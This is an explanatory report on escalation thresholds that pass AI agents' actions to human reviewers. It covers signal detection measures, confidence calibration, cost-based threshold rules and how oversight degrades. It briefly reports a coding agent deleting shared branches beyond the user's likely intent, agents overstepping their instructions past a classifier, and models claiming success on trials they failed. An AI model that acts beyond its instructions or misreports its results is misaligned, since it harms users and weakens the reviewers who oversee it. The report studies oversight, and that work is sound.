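# Confidence thresholds for escalating AI agents' decisions to people, and how they degrade as operators adapt

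## What an escalation threshold does

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by acting on other software, such as by running commands, editing files, sending emails or paying refunds. Most of these actions are routine, and a person who had to approve every one would gain little from having the agent. But a few can do irreversible damage, so developers give many agents a rule for when to stop and pass a decision to a person. This handover is called an escalation. The rule usually compares a number with a fixed limit, called the escalation threshold.

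*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build such systems, describes other ways of keeping a person involved. An agent can ask before every potentially consequential action, or it can act first and show the results for inspection afterwards. An escalation threshold lets the agent run alone in ordinary conditions and brings in a person only when the number crosses the limit. Rarer escalations save more human time, but safety depends on whether the right actions are escalated and on what the person then does.

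### One pass through the cycle

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a developer's machine. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user told the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

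With an escalation threshold in place, the agent might propose the delete command and have it scored before it runs. The scorer, which can be a set of fixed rules, a second model, or the agent itself, rates the command at, say, 85 on a risk scale from 0 to 100. Because the threshold is 60, the agent pauses and the command goes to a reviewer, the person who approves or rejects escalated actions. If the reviewer approves, the command runs and the branches are deleted; otherwise, the agent has to find another way or ask what the user meant. Had the command scored 40, it would have run without review.

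In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the definition of escalation requires the task to wait until the reviewer answers. So an escalation takes up the reviewer's attention and delays the agent, even when the action was fine.

A system can block an action without escalating it to a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model sorts actions into allowed and forbidden. When it blocks an action, it sends the refusal back to the agent, which looks for a safer route. The system brings in a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session.

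### Low confidence, high risk

These thresholds apply to either a confidence score or a risk score. A confidence score estimates the probability that the agent's decision is right, so the agent escalates when the score is low. In *Act or Escalate*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) have the agent make a prediction, estimate the probability p̂ that it is correct, and escalate if p̂ is below the threshold τ. A risk score estimates how dangerous an action is, so a high score triggers escalation. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) scores each of a coding agent's proposed actions from 0 to 100 and lets the action run only if its score is below the threshold.

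It follows that "raising the threshold" is ambiguous. A higher confidence threshold sends more decisions to people; a higher risk threshold sends fewer.

The scores also measure different things. An agent can be 99% sure that a customer is owed a $5,000 refund, and a person may still want to look before the money leaves. It can be 60% sure which of two polite phrasings the customer would prefer, and nobody needs to be asked. Many designs therefore use both. The rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) escalates if any of three conditions holds:

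- the estimated probability of success is below the confidence threshold;
- the action is irreversible;
- the action costs more than the agent's own spending limit.

*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) specifies when the system may automate a decision rather than when to escalate it. Confidence must be high enough and risk low enough, among other conditions. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that contact people, adds an escalation trigger for an agent stuck in a loop.

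Risk scores in practice can be coarse. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* recommends rating each tool low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change data, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money it can move. The threshold is then the line between two of these ratings, so a refund agent could look up orders freely but stop before a large payout.

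### What can happen to an action

In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The base rate, meaning the share of proposed actions that are harmful, is therefore 1%. The threshold escalates 8 of the 10 harmful actions and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. The reviewer then sees 107 escalations and rejects 6 of the 8 harmful actions and 5 of the 99 harmless ones.

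| | 10 harmful actions | 990 harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts without asking | 2 missed by the threshold | 891 done without delay |
| Agent escalates, reviewer approves | 2 missed by the reviewer | 94 done after a needless delay |
| Agent escalates, reviewer rejects | 6 stopped | 5 blocked by mistake |

Four harmful actions go through, two because no reviewer saw them and two because a reviewer approved them. Turan separates these two kinds of miss in his simulations, because changing the threshold can reduce one while increasing the other.

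In the table, the threshold's hit rate is the share of harmful actions it escalates, 8 in 10 (80%). Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it escalates, 99 in 990 (10%). The reviewer's hit rate is the share of escalated harmful actions they reject, 6 in 8 (75%), and their false-alarm rate is the share of escalated harmless actions they reject, 5 in 99 (about 5%). Together, the threshold and reviewer stop 60% of harmful actions, the product of their hit rates (0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60). Even a perfect reviewer could stop only 80%, because the threshold doesn't escalate the rest.

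The precision of escalations is the share of escalated actions that are harmful, which here is 8 in 107, or 7.5%. The reviewer opens about 13 escalations for each harmful one. Precision is this low even though the threshold lets 90% of harmless actions through, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful and the threshold still escalated the same shares of harmful and harmless actions, precision would drop below 1% without any fault in the scorer.

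Developers use other names for the same rates. Anthropic reports a false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions its classifier lets through (one minus the hit rate), and a false-positive rate, the share of benign actions it blocks. The full classifier let through 17% of real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Those rates are better than the invented ones above. But the 17% comes from only 52 actions, because such cases can be collected only when an agent attempts something dangerous in a real session and somebody notices.

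All of this assumes that people agree on which actions are harmful, and often they may not. Turan had a language model play three reviewers (cautious, pragmatic and strict on compliance) and label the same 125 coding actions, a set deliberately weighted toward hard cases. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less. A hit rate is only as reliable as its labels, so anyone who reports one should say who did the labelling.

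### Two numbers for a detector

A reviewer who stops fewer harmful actions than before may have become worse at recognising them, or may have become more willing to approve everything. The hit rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, provides a way to do so.

The theory imagines that each action leaves the reviewer with some impression of danger. Harmful actions leave a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, so the two groups overlap: some harmful commands look dull and some harmless ones look alarming. The reviewer rejects whatever exceeds a certain level. One quantity, sensitivity or d′ ("d prime"), measures how far apart the two groups are. The other, the criterion or c, measures where the reviewer has set the level. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal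 detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell harmful from harmless at all. A "yes" here is a rejection, so the reviewer leans towards rejecting when c is negative and towards approving when c is positive.

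For the reviewer in the example, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.3 and c about 0.5. This person discriminates fairly well and leans somewhat towards approval. If the hit rate falls to 4 in 8 and the reviewer rejects only 1 harmless action in 99, d′ is still 2.3 but c rises to about 1.2. The reviewer discriminates as well as before but is much readier to approve. If the hit rate falls to 4 in 8 and the reviewer instead rejects 17 harmless actions in 99, c is still about 0.5 but d′ drops to roughly 0.95, which means the reviewer has become worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. Better information on the screen might help in the second case, while the reviewer in the first might need fewer needless escalations or a reminder of the harm a miss can do. The first pattern also occurs in factory inspection, where Stanislaw and Todorov report that inspectors often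 find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because the criterion has moved.

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, doesn't show any of this. The reviewer in the example decides 100 of 107 escalations correctly, or 93%. Someone who approves everything without reading it stops nothing, yet gets 99 right, which also rounds to 93%.

A controlled test in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how accuracy can mislead. Five language models reviewed recommendations that were sound or contained one planted error. Some recommendations came with no account of their own checking, and others with accounts of increasing detail. Between no account and the most detailed one, pooled accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but the reviewers did not become worse at detecting errors. They still caught 99% or more of them, and d′ rose slightly, from 2.4 to 2.7. Accuracy fell because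 the models became more inclined to reject recommendations, with c moving from −0.94 to −1.58. They rejected 60% of the sound work, up from 39%. The test included no human reviewers, so whether people would shift the same way is unknown. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the same two measures to people who work with AI advice, and argues that studies of accuracy and trust alone overlook shifts in the criterion.

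The threshold is also a detector, with its own d′ (about 2.1 in the example) and its own c. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) models a person and an automated classifier as detectors with separate sensitivities. The reviewer sees only the actions that the threshold escalates. With the obviously safe actions removed, the rest probably look more alike, so the reviewer's d′ may be lower on escalations than on a random sample of the agent's work.

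The formulas assume that both groups of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. Testing this assumption would require reviewers to rate each action on a scale, because approve-or-reject decisions don't provide enough information. Small counts are a more immediate problem. If the reviewer had rejected 7 of the 8 harmful actions instead of 6, d′ would have risen from 2.3 to 2.8. With 8 out of 8, it would be infinite, since z(1) has no finite value. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms and 1 to the number of actions of each type, which gives a d′ of about 3.2 for 8 out of 8. More reliable estimates require many more harmful actions than one day supplies.

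### Three places to fail, and the people involved

The threshold and its reviewers together stop some share of harmful actions, 60% in the example. Degradation is a fall in that share over time, and any one of three parts can cause it on its own.

A threshold's effect depends partly on the score's calibration, meaning how closely stated confidence matches how often the agent is right. If decisions scored at 0.90 turn out right 90% of the time, the score is calibrated there. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant error in the score works like a change in the threshold. An agent that overstates its chances by five points, under a threshold of 0.90, escalates the same decisions as a calibrated agent under a threshold of 0.85. A risk score from 0 to 100 is not a probability, but it can drift in a similar way if actions that score 50 this month are more dangerous than those that scored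 50 last month.

A threshold can also stop suiting the agent's risks and workload even if nobody changes it. The right setting depends on how much harm a wrong action does compared with the burden of reviewing it, and both can change. If the agent gains access to a production database, a wrong action that isn't escalated does far more harm. If its output doubles to 2,000 actions a day at the same escalation rate, the same reviewer receives 214 escalations instead of 107.

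Reviewers may scrutinize escalations less as needless ones pile up. High approval rates are weak evidence of this on their own, because even a perfect reviewer in the running example would approve 99 of 107 escalations, or 93%. In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It suggested that manual review can become habitual, but acknowledged that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

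The total number of harmful actions stopped doesn't show whether the threshold or the reviewer has failed, and the two failures need different fixes. Suppose the total falls from six a day to three. The threshold may now be escalating only four of the ten harmful actions, while the reviewer rejects the same share as before. Or the threshold may still be escalating eight, while the reviewer now rejects only three.

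Different people are often responsible for the three parts. "Operator" here means any person or organisation that runs the agent, including the reviewers and whoever sets the threshold. The word is sometimes used more narrowly, as in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, where the operator is the person who inspects and approves actions. This report uses the broader sense because many different people or organisations can control the threshold. A survey in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), on AI agents that prescribe drugs, asks who should set the confidence level at which a case goes to a clinician. The possible answers include the AI company, a regulator, the hospital, an independent clinical board and the reviewing clinician. If the hospital sets the level, it faces the consequences of errors that aren't escalated, while the clinician has to work through the cases that are. When a developer works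 alone with a coding agent, the same person chooses the permission settings, answers the prompts and can switch them off.

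## Where the agent's confidence score comes from

A language model produces text, so an agent's developers have to choose how to get a confidence score from it. The five common sources are the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, a figure the agent states when asked, agreement among repeated attempts, the model's internal state, and a rating from a separate model.

Researchers usually compare these sources by how well they rank cases. The standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

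### Five sources of a score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each one. To score an action, a developer multiplies or averages the probabilities of the tokens in the command, then combines the results across the turns of the task. This needs no extra model calls, but the model's provider has to expose the probabilities. The score also measures how predictable the wording was, not whether the action was right. For example, if the agent could write the same harmless message in four ways, each version gets a low probability.

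The way a confidence score combines turns can greatly affect how well it separates successes from failures. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, scored five language models on 478 multi-turn tasks that required tools. More than half were customer-service requests to an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. For one model on the telecoms tasks, averaging a probability score over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using the first turn alone gave 0.23, so failures usually scored higher than successes. Of 240 combinations of model, task set and formula, 91 ranked cases worse than chance. An operator would have to test a formula on their own tasks before relying on it.

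A simpler method is to ask the agent for its probability of success, from 0 to 100. This works with any model and adds only a few words per step, or one extra pass over the transcript at the end. Bouchard and Chauhan found self-assessment the best of the methods that need little computation. They asked each model whether its task had succeeded and used the probability of the answer "True" as the score (a variant that again requires token probabilities). Results were uneven, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 on one set of tool-use tasks and between 0.23 and 0.66 on the airline tasks. Small models may not supply a figure at all. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) asked a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to add a confidence score to each action in a simulated web shop, and only 8% of its outputs contained a readable one.

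The developer can also run the task several times, with some randomness, and check whether the attempts agree. This can mean comparing which tools each run used, or having another model judge whether two runs reached the same outcome. The method doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, but each sample requires another full run. Bouchard and Chauhan used three extra runs per task. Agreement in the tools used had an average AUROC of 0.71, against 0.69 for self-assessment and 0.63 for token probabilities. These averages overstate the performance of all three methods, because they use the best variant of each method for each model and task set.

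Agreement is a poor measure of confidence when the agent makes the same mistake every time. On the telecoms tasks, gpt-4o-mini succeeded only 11% of the time, and the AUROC of judged agreement fell to 0.34. The developer also needs a safe copy of the environment, because a live agent can't pay the same refund four times to test its consistency. Resampling only the agent's next action would avoid this, but in a test with gpt-4o-mini on the airline tasks it reached an AUROC of 0.59 at best.

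A developer who has the model's parameters can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts success from the model's activations. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) took the activations at the end of each action, averaged them over the run, compressed them to 64 values and fitted a simple statistical model. A second probe tracked how the activations changed during a run. On command-line, database and Python tasks with three downloadable coding models, the better of the two probes had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for token probabilities.

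Probes add almost nothing to running costs, but fitting one requires runs with known outcomes, and a company that rents its model through a provider's interface usually can't see the activations. The largest model in the test had 14 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether probes do as well on the much larger models behind most commercial agents. The scores also summarised completed runs, whereas an escalation threshold requires a score before the agent acts.

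Finally, a separate model can rate the action. Claude Code's auto-mode classifier does this, though it judges risk rather than confidence. The rater needs only the action and its context, and the price depends on how thoroughly the rater examines them. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), reviewing agents explored a code repository before rating a patch (a proposed change to the code). An ordinary review cost $0.23 per task, and one with instructions to look for bugs cost $0.52.

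A separate rater can make the same mistakes as the agent. In a small comparison on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, and Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, by 19 points. Both models overestimated both sets of patches. A panel of raters does not necessarily help either. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to forecast success before any work began, all three agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct.

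### Calibration and how to measure it

For a score to be calibrated, stated confidence has to match the share of right decisions at every level. Checking this takes a record of past decisions with their scores and outcomes. Suppose an agent has made 100 decisions and used only three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
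| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram plots how often an agent is right against its stated confidence. If the score is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here all three points lie below it because the agent is overconfident at every level.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the share of decisions at each level:

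ECE = 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.13

Real scores take many values, so analysts first sort them into bins, often ten of equal width. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the choice of bins can change which method looks best.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the decision was right, 0 if wrong), so it needs no bins. At 0.95 confidence, a right decision adds 0.0025 to the total before averaging and a wrong one adds 0.9025, so confident mistakes raise the score the most. Lower scores are better, and the score in the example is 0.20.

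ECE doesn't measure how well a confidence score separates good decisions from bad. Suppose the agent had given every decision a confidence of 0.68, its overall success rate. As Lin and colleagues note, a constant score like this is perfectly calibrated but contains no information about which decisions are wrong. Its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is 0.22, slightly worse than the overconfident agent's, because the Brier score also depends on that separation. Mammen and colleagues got a similar result on Python tasks with DeepSeek-Coder. After they adjusted a token-probability score to match past outcomes, its ECE was 0.002, but its AUROC was 0.52, which means it ranked runs about as well as chance.

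The agent in the table has the opposite problem. Every figure it gives is too high, yet its AUROC is 0.74. A developer can fix this by recalibrating the scores, here by replacing 0.95 with 0.86, 0.75 with 0.60 and 0.55 with 0.35. On these 100 decisions, the ECE drops to zero and the Brier score to 0.18. The AUROC stays at 0.74 because the order of the cases hasn't changed. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) reports the same pattern on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A standard correction cut the ECE of a token-probability score from 0.42 to 0.14 and left its AUROC at 0.61.

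A threshold works only if the scores have both properties. At a threshold of 0.90, the agent in the table acts alone on the 50 decisions it scores at 0.95. An operator who trusts the scores would expect two or three of these decisions to be wrong, but seven are. With the constant score of 0.68, any threshold escalates either every decision or none.

An operator can work around poor calibration by setting the threshold from past outcomes. If decisions scored 0.95 have been right 86% of the time, and that is good enough, the operator can let the agent act alone at 0.95 even though the score overstates its accuracy. This rule is safe only while the relation between scores and outcomes holds.

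### What many steps add

Suppose a task takes twenty steps, the agent has a 99% chance of getting each one right, and any wrong step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Even with perfectly calibrated step scores, a per-step threshold of 0.95 never triggers an escalation, and nearly one task in five fails.

Steps are rarely independent, though, so multiplying their scores doesn't give a reliable score for the task. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent whose two steps both depend on the same coin flip. Each step has a 50% chance of success and a confidence score of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. But the task succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails. The step scores are perfectly calibrated in both cases. Real agents also notice and repair some of their mistakes,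 which is another reason the product is unreliable.

Developers have to decide whether a confidence score covers one step or the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, defines the two separately and notes that few benchmarks allow turn-by-turn evaluation. Hathidara attaches a confidence to each step but checks it against whether the task eventually succeeds, because there may be no single right next step. This approach is better suited to deciding whether to continue a task than whether to allow a particular command, since an agent can complete its task and delete somebody else's work along the way. Most tests of agents' calibration use task success as the outcome, so they give only indirect evidence on whether a threshold would catch a harmful action.

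Early mistakes also distort later scores. If the agent picks the wrong tool at the start, each later step may follow sensibly from the one before, and the agent can end up highly confident in a wrong result. Zhang and colleagues therefore score the whole run. Their method computes 48 features from the token probabilities, such as how confidence shifts between steps, and combines them in a weighted sum fitted to runs with known outcomes. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.66 for stated confidence. Ranking barely improved, with an AUROC of 0.64 compared with 0.61.

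### How well calibrated are agents?

Early evidence from question answering was fairly encouraging. According to Lin and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions when given a suitable prompt. Agents that carry out long tasks have been less well calibrated.

Kaddour and colleagues gave three leading models of early 2026 the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems that require changes to several files. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the probability of success before the work began, after reading the finished patch, or after reading the patch with instructions to look for bugs. The table gives the average estimate minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

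| Model | Tasks solved | Before the work | After reading the patch | After hunting for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35 | +39 | +26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 | +55 | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 | +34 | +20 |

The estimates also ranked tasks poorly, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58 after an ordinary review. Estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better for all three models, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. One possible reason is that reading a plausible patch raises an agent's confidence even when the patch is wrong. On a task that involved a browser's dark mode, the estimate before the work was 45%, and the accompanying comment said that the agent might not know the exact setting to use. The reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82% after reading the patch, but the patch failed.

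Under ordinary review, 72% of the failed patches scored 0.7 or higher, so a threshold of 0.7 would have let them through without escalation. Hunting for bugs reduced that share to 45%. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug hunt lowered scores on good and bad patches by about the same amount, which recalibration could have done for less money. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered scores more on failed patches, but again the sample is too small to rule out chance.

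Agents are also overconfident outside coding. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose agents predicted human decisions such as loan approvals, found that 201 of 304 self-estimates were too high. *From Language to Action* (2026) tested language models as controllers of a simulated robot, and every model that failed any trials reported success in at least some of them. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every trial it failed.

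In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether agents' confidence estimates improve as they work and gather evidence. They ran ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 software tasks and, after each tool call, asked the agent for the probability that it would finish successfully. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first helped rank those tasks above the ones they would fail, but their confidence also rose gradually on the tasks they failed.

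Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell instead when they asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, while the actual success rate was 27%. Confidence fell more on successful runs (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points), and AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.21, but only because the average passed the true success rate as it fell. A threshold on this score would bring in a person late in the task whether or not anything was going wrong. The two studies may disagree because Barkan and colleagues questioned the working agent itself, while Kaddour and colleagues had another agent read the partial run. The studies also used different models and tasks.

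An agent's position in a task can make its confidence score look better than it is. Hathidara predicted success using only the step number and the length of the output, and got AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.86. In experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. They also found that averaging over a whole run can hide overconfidence that appears only late in the run.

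Training can improve confidence scores. Hathidara rewarded the small Qwen model for stating confidences with good Brier scores against the eventual outcome. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, AUROC rose from between 0.46 and 0.58 to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of this gain probably comes from getting the model to state a confidence at all, since a missing figure counted as 0.5. But after removing the effects of step number and output length, the trained scores still had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.81, against roughly 0.5 before training. In live runs of simulated household tasks, ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent's confidence at its first step predicted which tasks it was likely to fail, but its scores were less good at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

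### How the meaning of 0.9 can change

Calibration is specific to a model and a mix of tasks. Suppose a refund agent gives a confidence of 0.9 to two kinds of request. It is right on 95% of the routine ones and 60% of the unusual ones. If six in seven of these requests are routine, it is right 90% of the time overall and the score is calibrated. Then the company starts selling a new product, and half the requests scored at 0.9 are now unusual. The share of wrong decisions at that score rises from 10% to 22.5%, even though the model and the threshold haven't changed.

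Calibration can vary widely with the task. Zhang and colleagues asked for stated confidence in the same way on three sets of questions. ECE was 0.12 on short factual questions, 0.45 on GPQA and 0.66 on Humanity's Last Exam, probably because accuracy falls much faster than stated confidence as questions get harder. They also trained a version of their whole-run calibrator on several datasets and applied it to GAIA, a set of tool-use tasks outside its training data. It had the lowest ECE of the methods they compared, so training on varied data may make calibration less dependent on the task.

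Changing the model can move the score in either direction. On single-step Python tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, with no such trend among GPT or Llama models. If an operator replaces an older Claude model with a newer one, a score of 0.9 could therefore be safer than before, and the old threshold could escalate more decisions than it needs to. An operator who switches to another company's model has less evidence for predicting the change. In the SWE-bench Pro tests, the estimates after an ordinary review were 34 points too high for Claude Opus 4.5 and 55 points too high for Gemini 3 Pro.

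Retraining can also damage the ranking. Before Hathidara trained the Qwen model, a score based on its token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did. Training made the model's word choices far more predictable, and in two of the three environments the same formula then ranked steps worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.40 and 0.43. Steps from failed runs tended to score higher than steps from successful ones. The model was small and the training deliberately changed how it expresses confidence, so a vendor's routine update might do less damage. Recalibration can't repair this damage, because it adjusts the scores without changing their order.

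## How the threshold is calculated

An operator can calculate an escalation threshold from the cost of a review and the cost of an error. Suppose having a person check a refund costs a company $5 in time and delay, and a wrong refund costs it $100.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is right. If the agent escalates, the company pays $5 either way. If the agent acts, the company pays nothing when the decision is right and $100 when it is wrong, which averages (1 − p) × $100. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

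cost of review < (1 − p) × cost of error

or, rearranged, when

p < 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of error).

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, the threshold is 1 − 5/100, or 0.95. At a confidence of 0.97, acting costs $3 on average, which is less than a review, so the agent should act. At 0.90, acting costs $10 on average, so the agent should ask. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs twice as much as a review, the threshold is 0.50, and if it costs a thousand times as much, the threshold is 0.999.

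The rule also works for a risk score if the score is a real probability of harm. The refund agent would then escalate any decision with a score above 5%. A rating from 0 to 100 has to be matched to past outcomes first.

The rule assumes that the reviewer corrects every error and that the agent's confidence score is calibrated. If the reviewer makes mistakes, a review is worth less, which lowers the threshold. A constant bias in the score has the same effect as changing the threshold. If a refund agent always overstates its chance of being right by three points, its effective threshold is 0.92. A decision with a 93% chance of being right then goes through at an average cost of $7, when a review would have cost $5. If the agent understates its chance by three points, the effective threshold is 0.98, and the company pays $5 to review a decision with a 97% chance of being right, which would have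 cost $3 on average.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction. In the worst case, underconfidence wastes the cost of one review on a decision, while overconfidence lets through a decision that is almost certainly wrong. An operator who knows that the bias is a constant three points can cancel it by setting the threshold at 0.98, but real biases are rarely constant.

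In a long task, the threshold also depends on how much work remains. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior agent that can hand a half-finished task to a more reliable senior one. Escalating early saves the cost of the junior agent's remaining steps, so the threshold starts higher and falls as the task nears its end. With the refund prices and a senior agent that never errs, the threshold is 0.97 when ten steps remain at $0.20 each, and 0.95 when none remain. This version of the formula compares escalating now with finishing alone, but not with working for a few more steps and then deciding.

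### Where the rule comes from

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described it for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. The system rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. For any given error rate, this rule rejects as few inputs as possible. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a later version that assigns a loss of 1 to an error and a loss of c to a rejection, and the system rejects when its top probability is at most 1 − c. Setting c = 5/100 gives the refund agent's threshold. Because c can differ from case to case, a decision that takes an hour to review can have a lower threshold than one that takes a minute.

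The system only has to determine whether its chance of being right is above or below the threshold, not the exact chance. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Calibration therefore matters most near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.95, a score that is badly wrong between 0.3 and 0.6 does no harm as long as the score and the true probability are both below 0.95.

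Chow's rule is a special case of cost-sensitive classification, in which a system picks whichever option has the lowest expected cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets this out with a cost matrix, a table with a price for every combination of choice and truth. The refund agent's matrix would be:

| | Agent's decision is right | Agent's decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
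| Agent acts | $0 | $100 |
| Agent escalates | $5 | $5 |

A matrix makes it easy to drop some of the simple rule's assumptions. If delaying a correct refund annoys customers, for example, the operator can raise the bottom-left figure to $8 and recalculate.

Calculating the threshold this way depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, an agent that is overconfident about refunds and underconfident about address changes needs a different threshold for each.

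### The thresholds that models apply by themselves

An operator can also let the model decide when to escalate by telling it to ask when it is unsure. The model then applies a threshold that nobody has set. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured these implicit thresholds in eight models, two from each of four families. The tasks came from records of real human decisions: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

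Each test had two turns. The model first read a case and made a prediction, with one sentence of reasoning. It then saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. Most cases came with a hint about how predictable they were. In a loan case, for example, the model might read that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans.

Because the hints varied, the researchers could plot how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the results and took the accuracy at which it crossed 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold.

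| Family | Lower implicit threshold | Higher implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini, 53% | GPT-5-nano, 91% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B, 56% | 397B, 81% |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick, 92% | Llama 3.3 70B, over 100% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B, 85% | Mixtral 8x7B, over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. The prompts in this part gave no costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But an operator whose errors cost four times as much as a review needs a threshold of 75%. With the same prompt, GPT-5-mini would act on many decisions it should escalate, and GPT-5-nano would escalate many it should handle. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold, so an operator who switches models would have to measure the threshold again.

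The researchers then removed the hints. They matched each model's new escalation rate to the hinted accuracy that had produced the same rate, and treated that accuracy as the model's estimate of its own. This produced the 304 self-estimates mentioned earlier, one for each combination of model and condition, of which 201 were overconfident. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxicity condition. The method is indirect and assumes that removing the hint changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy, but a model might also escalate more readily because it has less information.

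Telling a model the costs can help, especially if it also reasons at length. The next table shows how often two models made the choice the cost rule requires when an error costs four times as much as a review.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

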